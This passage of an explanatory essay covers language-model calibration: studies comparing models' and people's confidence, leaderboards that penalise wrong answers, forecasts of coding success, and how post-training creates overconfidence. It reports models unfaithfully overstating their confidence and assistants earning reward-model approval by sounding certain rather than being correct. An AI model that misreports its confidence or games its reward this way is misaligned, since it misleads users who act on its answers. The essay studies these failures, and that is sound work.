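| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | Facts about a university (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 / 9.7 | 18.0 / 15.5 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 / 16.1 | 17.1 / 13.8 / 17.2 | 22.7 / 16.3 / 22.9 |
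| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 9.8 / 16.5 | 17.8 / 16.7 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 14.1 / 16.2 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 14.8 / 13.2 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 14.1 / 17.5 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to over 14. People lowered their estimates in all three studies. This made the estimates significantly more accurate for the sketches and marginally so for the university questions. For the trivia, people lowered them too far, to below the 11 expected from tossing a coin.

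In the table, Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both studies that included it, and Claude Sonnet's improved on the trivia, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's never improved. This doesn't quite match Carnegie Mellon's own news article (Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*), which says that only the humans appeared able to adjust. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so any failure to adjust is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

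A model would gain most from consulting people if the model and the people were unsure about different questions. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between average human and average model confidence on a question. Cash and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between people's and ChatGPT's confidence on the sketches, but mostly weak correlations on the trivia. The participants in both projects were ordinary volunteers. Cash and colleagues suggest that domain experts would be a fairer match for the best models. Experts may well know the limits of their knowledge in their own field better than volunteers answering trivia questions do.

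### Whether models show a Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the least competent people overestimate themselves most. They argued that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognize that they have done it badly. Other psychologists have offered a simpler explanation, which Michael and colleagues cite. Self-ratings are noisy, so they vary less than actual scores, and people tend to rate themselves too highly. As with the hard and easy questions in the earlier example, these two effects are enough to make weak students overestimate themselves, even if they are no worse than strong students at seeing their own mistakes.

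Ghosh and Panday (2026) argue in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* that weak models show the effect. They asked each of four models 6,000 questions from four standard tests.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 0.14 |
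| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 0.10 |

Three of the models stated an average confidence between 95% and 100%. If confidence hardly varies between models, the least accurate model will have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, whether or not it is worse at judging itself. The correlations are relevant to self-judgement, but they don't support the claim that the least accurate model is worse at it. Kimi K2's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as Claude Haiku's, and the most accurate model was the worst at distinguishing them.

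The data also have faults. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test where random guessing would score 25%, so the software probably misread many of its answers. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of 16.1, but on a scale from 0 to 100, an average that high limits the standard deviation to about 7. Without Kimi K2, three models remain, and the middle one has the smallest gap.

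Sun and colleagues base a different argument on how accuracy changes with confidence within each model. When GPT-4o's or o1's stated confidence was 10 points lower, its accuracy was about 25 points lower, so its overconfidence was worst when its confidence was lowest. Among people, the same drop in confidence came with a drop in accuracy of only about 5 points. Sun and colleagues interpret the contrast as a stark form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a model cannot detect what its training data lacked.

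A steep slope means that a model's stated confidence stays within a narrow band near the top of the scale, so "90%" already indicates serious doubt. Relabelling the confidence values could correct this, as with Model B. Random error in confidence doesn't explain the steep slope, because it makes accuracy change less than confidence does, which is consistent with the human results. The result also doesn't fit the original effect, which concerns the less competent, because the slope was steeper for GPT-4o and o1 than for the less accurate Llama 3.1.

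The evidence so far doesn't show that weak models are especially bad at recognising their weakness. A better test would compare how well models of different strength tell their right answers from their wrong ones, using a measure that corrects for accuracy, such as meta-d′.

### Newer models

Pawitan and Holmes (2024) found in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model strongly overstated their confidence on logic and probability puzzles. More recent models still do this on hard questions, though the size of the error now varies widely between them.

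The longest public record comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions compiled by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model states a confidence with its answer. The leaderboard (Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*) reports a root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. For comparison, the last column gives each model's percentage of wrong answers, which is the error it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

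| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 95.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |

When *Humanity's Last Exam* appeared, calibration errors above 80 were normal, and those of the leading models are now between 20 and about 50. Much of the fall comes from higher accuracy, because a model that gets more questions right has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only slightly lower than it would be if the model always claimed to be certain. The second-place model is equally accurate but has an error of 20, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust its confidence. Progress has also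 been uneven. In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam already listed a model with an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34, which is lower than the error of the November 2026 leader.

Two features of the exam exaggerate overconfidence. Its compilers kept only questions that several leading models had failed, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict overconfidence. Many of the official answers are also wrong, so a model that is confident and correct can be marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from the exam that found 86 to be faulty. Removing them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%. A model with those scores that gave 90% confidence to every question would appear overconfident by 43 points before the removal and by 11 after it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower rate of faulty questions,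 with wrong or unphysical official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. The leaderboard is best used to compare models with one another, since they all face the same faulty answers.

Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model misjudges its reliability or misreports it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google, 2026) separates the two. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimate from the agreement between repeated answers. If a model diagnoses papulopustular rosacea in six runs out of ten, a faithful report of its confidence in that diagnosis is about 60%. A report of 95% is unfaithful even if the diagnosis is correct.

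GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 for how faithfully they expressed their confidence across ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect, even with a prompt designed to help them express uncertainty. The much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 with the same kind of prompt. It answered only 28% of the questions correctly, against 69% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's greater knowledge had not made its stated confidence more faithful. Special training raised two small models to 0.83 and 0.84, which suggests that much of the mismatch comes from how models report their confidence and that developers can reduce it. Even a perfectly faithful model would report close to 100% confidence in a wrong diagnosis if it gave that diagnosis every time.

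## Predicting success and declining to answer

When a task takes a long time, a model needs to estimate its chance of success before starting and use that estimate to decide whether to attempt the task. A software agent that spends two hours on a repair and only then reports that it has probably failed has used up time in which an engineer could have done the job.

### Forecasting success on coding tasks

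In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in one attempt. They told the models not to solve the task, warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake, and allowed only a percentage as the reply. Each model attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because those models could otherwise solve the task before forecasting.

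Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than less capable ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise. AUROC started low, though, and most Claude models still ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

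In the second experiment, the model played a contractor and received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it failed, while a declined job paid nothing. Earlier offers, code and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

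Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average, and so did declining everything. If $h$ is the share of solvable jobs that a model accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones, then

$$\text{expected profit per offer} = \tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

Perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per offer. A model that accepts 98% of the solvable jobs and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 4 cents. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents, although its ranking of the jobs may not have changed.

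Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in roughly this way. Its AUROC did not rise over the nine offers and its average forecast fell only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits grew. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, whereas Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts still above 50% at the ninth offer. Some models failed to adjust even though the instructions explicitly told them that a failed job was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful afterwards.

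The choice of tasks probably made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. This let them give nearly all the models the same sequences, but it excluded tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model could therefore do well by knowing what language models generally find hard, without knowing its own strengths.

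### Good choices from bad estimates

A contractor who cares only about average earnings should accept any job with more than a 50% chance of success. The models' cut-off was higher. Barkan and colleagues found that they could predict nearly all of each model's choices by assuming it accepted jobs above a cut-off and declined those below it, if the cut-off could vary with the money the model had made so far.

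The cut-off also gives a measure of how heavily a model weighs losses. Let $u(w)$ be the value that a model places on having $w$ dollars. At the cut-off probability $p_T$, accepting and declining are equally good:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Rearranging gives the value of a lost dollar relative to that of a gained one:

$$\frac{u(w)-u(w-1)}{u(w+1)-u(w)} = \frac{p_T}{1-p_T}$$

With a cut-off of 80%, a loss weighs four times as much as a gain. The fitted values showed that every model was somewhat risk-averse at every level of wealth. This explains how a modest fall in a model's forecasts could greatly reduce the number of jobs it accepted.

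Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were at fault. The cut-offs are good evidence that stated confidence and choices go together, but weaker evidence that the confidence drives the choice. The model wrote both in a single line, percentage first, so a "yes" after "90%" may partly reflect a habit of writing consistent text. The finding that every model's value function rises with money adds little, because by the formula above, any cut-off between 0 and 100% produces a rising function. Even a model with a 99% cut-off would show the same result.

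A high cut-off could also reflect inflated estimates instead of aversion to risk. If a model usually succeeds at 50% of the jobs to which it gives an 80% chance of success, a risk-neutral contractor with the same inflated estimates should accept only jobs it rates above 80%. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the difference matters little to someone who uses the model, because in either case a stricter cut-off can make up for inflated estimates as long as the model ranks the jobs well.

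### Estimates made during the work

The third experiment tested whether a model's forecasts improve once it has looked at the problem. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a software project. Each of ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its repair. The researchers told each model that they would judge it on the accuracy of these estimates, not on its success.

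All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. For four models, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' confidence estimates became more informative early in a task and less informative later. At first, confidence rose quickly on tasks the models would complete successfully. Later it rose gradually on tasks they would fail, until their AUROC was lower than at the first step. A plausible reason is that edited files and vanished error messages look like progress whether or not the repair is correct. An agent that calls an engineer only when its confidence drops would therefore seldom call one. Several Sonnet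 models' estimates became more informative again when they reviewed the submitted repair, so a separate review at the end may be more useful than a running estimate.

The newest models in these experiments were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, and today's agents complete much longer tasks. Barkan and colleagues also had no human results for comparison, since paying programmers to attempt the same repairs would have been expensive. They warn that an agent that could predict which steps of a cyberattack would fail would be more useful to a criminal, because a failed step can give the attacker away.

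### Solving a problem or passing it on

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) didn't ask models for a percentage. Instead, they had each model decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They tested six small open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths and science questions.

To find out which questions a model could solve, the researchers had it answer each one five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right answers, because guessing is easier there. The maths rule is generous, since a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) of getting at least one of five right. A clinic would need a stricter rule because a patient gets only one diagnosis.

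Yang and colleagues scored the choices with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two options. An option's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with how often it chose that option when it should have. Perfect choices score 1, and a model that always tries to solve the problem can score at most 0.5.

Without training, the two smallest models attempted all 722 Python problems. They solved 56% and 68% on the first attempt, and their macro F1 scores were 0.36 and 0.41. On maths, the four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored between 0.49 and 0.53 before training, and the two from the OLMo2 family scored 0.67 and 0.74.

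Training a model to make this choice can change the abilities it is supposed to judge. When the researchers trained models only to copy the correct choice, the models kept on average just 34% of their performance in maths and 20% in science, so the training labels no longer matched the models' abilities. With reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a reward when its choice matches the label, average performance stayed about the same as before training, and macro F1 reached 0.75 to 0.89 in maths and 0.57 to 0.69 in science.

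A version of Qwen3-4B trained on a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and was able to solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices about whether to solve a problem were correct, slightly below the 81.8% it would have reached by attempting every problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

Deciding in advance was not much less accurate than checking finished work. On maths, the reinforcement-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, while a method that generates five full answers and checks whether they agree scored 0.78. The model used about 150 tokens (short pieces of text) to make its advance decision.

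Some of the skill carried over to new material. On a harder collection of maths problems, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 91% of the easiest group and 6% of the hardest. After training on maths or science alone, the two smallest models reached macro F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.64 on the Python problems. But they still attempted too many of these problems, taking on 83% to 92% of them when they could solve less than 70% on the first try.

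Yang and colleagues also checked whether the trained models had merely learned which problems are hard for everyone. They measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, solved each Python problem. The correlation between a trained model's choice and its own success rate was between 0.22 and 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rate. The correlation between its choice and OLMoE's success rate was at most 0.09 after controlling for the trained model's own. The trained models also chose somewhat better than a rule that delegated the same number of problems by picking the ones OLMoE failed most often.

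This is better evidence of self-knowledge than most earlier experiments on models predicting each other gave, but the comparison was easy. OLMoE is a small model from another family, so its failures may be a poor measure of general difficulty. Averaging the results of many models, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would be a harder test.

The researchers let the small models send maths problems to a much larger one. Qwen3-4B alone was right 69% of the time, and the large model 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose which problems to send, the pair reached 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of problems was chosen at random. Sending every problem would still have been the most accurate policy, but it would have cost more. The label depended only on the small model's own results, so the model could judge when to delegate without estimating how good the large model was or comparing itself with anyone.

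### The threshold for answering

Often no stronger system is waiting, and the alternative to an answer is "I don't know". Whether a model should say so depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability $c$ can expect

$$c - k(1-c)$$

points from answering. This is above zero when $c > k/(1+k)$. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, one therefore sets

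$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The same ratio appeared in the job offers, where it measured how heavily a model with a given cut-off weighed a loss. The table shows how the penalty changes the value of an answer that a model is 70% confident in, assuming that confidence is accurate.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected points at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 |
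| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 |

In the first row, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, and most tests for models use this kind of grading. Setting the threshold requires judging consequences, and the person who will bear them can usually do this better than the model. A threshold near zero might be justified for a pub quiz, and one well above 0.9 for a question about a drug dose. If someone competent will answer when the model abstains, abstaining is worth more than 0 and the threshold rises.

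The two imaginary models from the first section each got 70 of 100 questions right, but they score differently under this rule. With a threshold of 0.75, Model A abstains on every question because its confidence is always 70%, so it scores 0. It would score −20 if it answered everything. Model B answers only the 60 questions on which it has 90% confidence, gets 57 right, and scores $57 - 3 \times 3 = 48$.

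At a threshold of 0.5, Model B's poor calibration lowers its score. It has 60% confidence in its other 40 answers, so it gives them too, but only 32.5% of them are right. It scores $70 - 30 = 40$. With relabelled confidence, it would have left those 40 out and scored $57 - 3 = 54$.

### Accuracy and restraint

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they were meant to have answers that only an expert in the field would know. The models have no search engine or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is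 better than being wrong.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A wrong answer therefore costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

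$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions} - \text{correct}}$$

The first results, in November 2025, were poor. Only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku ranked higher despite answering less than half as many questions correctly.

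A year later, the best scores are far higher, on a harder set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions. The top three net scores in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores do not yet include the models released in November.

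Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in these standings, at 68%. Its net score implies that it answered another 22% wrongly, which is 69% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% hallucination rate and its net score together imply an accuracy between 58% and 59%. The next table gives approximate results per 100 questions, along with the score each model would get if the penalty for a wrong answer were zero or 3 points.

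| | Right | Wrong | Neither | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 | 58.5 | 54 | 45 |

The order reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point, a threshold of roughly 0.35. Claude Fable 5.1 may suit someone who checks every answer anyway, but Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on the answers without checking them. The last column assumes that a heavier penalty would not change the models' behavior. The instructions don't specify a penalty, and a model told that it would lose 3 points for a mistake might abstain more often.

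Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the Gemini 4 series, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because a higher accuracy at that rate would have put it among the top three by net score. Even a model that knows very little can have a low rate by declining to answer, and one that never answers has a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that runs without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

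The most accurate models still guess often. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and reported that it had a hallucination rate of 59%. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, had a rate of 55%.

A model can judge itself well and still have a high hallucination rate. Of the answers from Claude Fable 5.1 that were plainly right or wrong, about 76% were right. If a model has exactly a 76% chance of being right on each of 90 questions and estimates that chance correctly, it should answer all 90 when the penalty is 1, and each of its roughly 22 mistakes will count as a hallucination. The rate also becomes harder to keep low as accuracy rises, because the questions the model still doesn't answer correctly are increasingly those on which it is confidently wrong.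 Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate includes the model's confidence in each answer, which would be needed to distinguish deliberate risk-taking from poor self-knowledge.

The share of correct answers among the questions a model attempts is more useful than either figure for choosing between the model and a specialist. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is about 93%, again leaving out partly correct answers. A lawyer who knows that she is right 85% of the time on comparable questions has reason to accept the answers this model gives and to work on the rest herself. But the 93% is an average over many fields, and Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that different models led in different fields, so she would need the figure for her own branch of law.

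Whether developers work on restraint depends partly on how others rank their models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index that gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model fails to get right. Once a model gets more than half of all the questions right, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer therefore lowers its index score by more than replacing one with a right answer raises it. Restraint also helped under an earlier version of the index, where Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's rise partly to fewer hallucinations.

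### Questions without an answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that an expert could supply, but users also ask questions that nobody could answer without more information. For example, a user may ask which form of rosacea a patient has and mention only that her face is red. The model may be able to name the most likely form, and may even be confident that no other form is more likely, but the description isn't enough to determine which form she has.

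AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests whether models recognise such questions. Its 20 existing and adapted datasets include questions with no known answer, questions that leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise, and questions that depend on personal opinion or on facts that may have changed since the model's training. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

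Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average. The decline appeared even in maths and science, on which developers train reasoning models most heavily. One likely cause is that nearly every problem in such training has a solution, so the training rarely rewards a model for noticing that a number is missing. A carefully written instruction made the models abstain more often, which suggests that some of them could detect when to abstain but did not do so by default. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless concluded that instructions do not fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

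These failures need a different remedy than a missing fact does. If the model doesn't know which drug treats a rare form of rosacea, it can pass the question to a dermatologist. If the question omits the patient's symptoms, the dermatologist can't answer it either, and the model should ask for them. A model that estimates only its own chance of being right will produce a low estimate in both cases, or a high one in the second case if it fills in the missing symptoms itself.

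## How training produces and reduces overconfidence

A base model learns only to predict text, which is good training for calibration. At each step of pre-training, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually follows. Log loss is a proper scoring rule (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*), so the model gets the lowest average loss by giving each possible next piece a probability equal to its real frequency.

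Suppose the training text contains many exam questions that look alike to the model, and that the answer printed after them is C in 70% of cases. If the model gives C a probability of $q$, its average loss on whether the answer is C is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.61 when $q$ is 0.7 and 1.39 when $q$ is 0.99. False certainty more than doubles the loss, and further training reduces it.

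However, the model learns how often claims appear in text, which can differ from how often they are true. If most of what people have written about a skin disease repeats an old mistake, a well-trained base model will give the mistake a high probability. Pre-training doesn't calibrate stated confidence either, because "I am 80% sure" in the training text reflects the writer's confidence, not the model's accuracy.

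### From base model to assistant

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. To test whether overconfidence came from post-training itself or from the chat format, which divides a conversation into user and assistant turns, they ran each post-trained model both with the chat format and with the plain prompt they gave the base model.

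| | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
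| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Post-training made every model more accurate and less well calibrated. On average it added 0.13 to the ECE, and the chat format added another 0.03. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the questions, so an ECE of 0.42 means that it put nearly all its probability on the letter it chose, whether or not it knew the answer. (The paper describes an ECE that covers all four options. But a model that was always fully certain and right 58% of the time would score only 0.21 on that measure, so the figures probably describe the chosen answer alone.)

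Base models are much worse at stating their confidence. When asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, they had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.17 and 0.52, while the post-trained models in chat format had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that answered "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65.

Outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading commercial models because companies rarely release the base versions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did document the effect of post-training on calibration.

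### More confidence in one's own answer

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message.

Averaged over the six models, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the answer in the assistant's turn. The difference was 27 points when the models chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points for P(True). It varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 11 points.

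Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would make some sense if the model had chosen the answer, but in the multiple-choice experiment the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones. Models' tendency to agree with users doesn't explain the bias either, because it would have raised confidence in the user's answer.

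When a model has to choose between its own diagnosis and a physician's, its own may start with an 18-point advantage unrelated to the patient if it appears in the model's turn and the physician's appears in the user's message. Putting both diagnoses in the user's message would remove the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend a similar step to get better confidence scores: showing the model its answer as if the user had written it. For stated percentages, this lowered the ECE by 0.18 on average. Some of that improvement is automatic, because anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence brings it closer to its accuracy. The ECE doesn't measure whether the model also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

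### Why assistants become overconfident

Training on human preferences is one cause of overconfidence. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Jixuan Leng and others found in 2025 that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. An assistant trained with such a reward model can raise its scores in any subject by sounding more confident, without learning more about it. This bias plausibly arises because the people rating answers can judge how confident an answer sounds more easily than they can check whether it is correct.

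Preference training may also narrow the range of answers. Jiancong Xiao and others describe a "preference collapse" in which the model neglects other answers that could be correct and concentrates its probability on the one it favours.

Training on checked answers does not reward or penalise a model's stated confidence. Developers use this method to teach models to reason about maths and code, where software can check the result. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and adding "I am 100% sure" to every answer does not lower the reward.

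Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. Training raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence afterwards had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would get the same scores.

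The ECE had still fallen from 0.53 because the model was now right more often. The damage showed on six other sets of questions, where training hardly changed the model's accuracy and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A developer who measures calibration only on the kind of question used in training could therefore conclude that training had improved it.

Whether training appears to increase overconfidence also depends on how confidence is measured. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths with a reward for correct answers only, and its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. They measured overconfidence as the part of the ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. On five maths tests, this rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence computed from the model's probabilities. For stated confidence, it fell from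 0.426 to 0.363 because accuracy had risen by 11 points. But the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so it had become nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

A reward for correctness allows a model to put all its probability on a single response but doesn't require it to, because any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward. Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that such a reward inevitably causes this collapse. But the reward does nothing to prevent it, and a model that has learned to be certain on questions it can answer may stay certain on those it can't.

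### The argument that tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to pre-training and to the tests developers use to judge their models. Kalai and colleagues first show that training on text leads to errors even if the text contains none. For example, no pattern in the text allows a model to work out a stranger's birthday. If a base model has learned how sentences about birthdays go, but not this person's date, the best it can do is give each of the 365 days a probability of about 0.3%. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but whatever date the model writes will almost certainly be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

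Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

They propose changing how established tests are scored instead of adding new tests for hallucination. A wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, the penalty already derived for a confidence threshold of $t$. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

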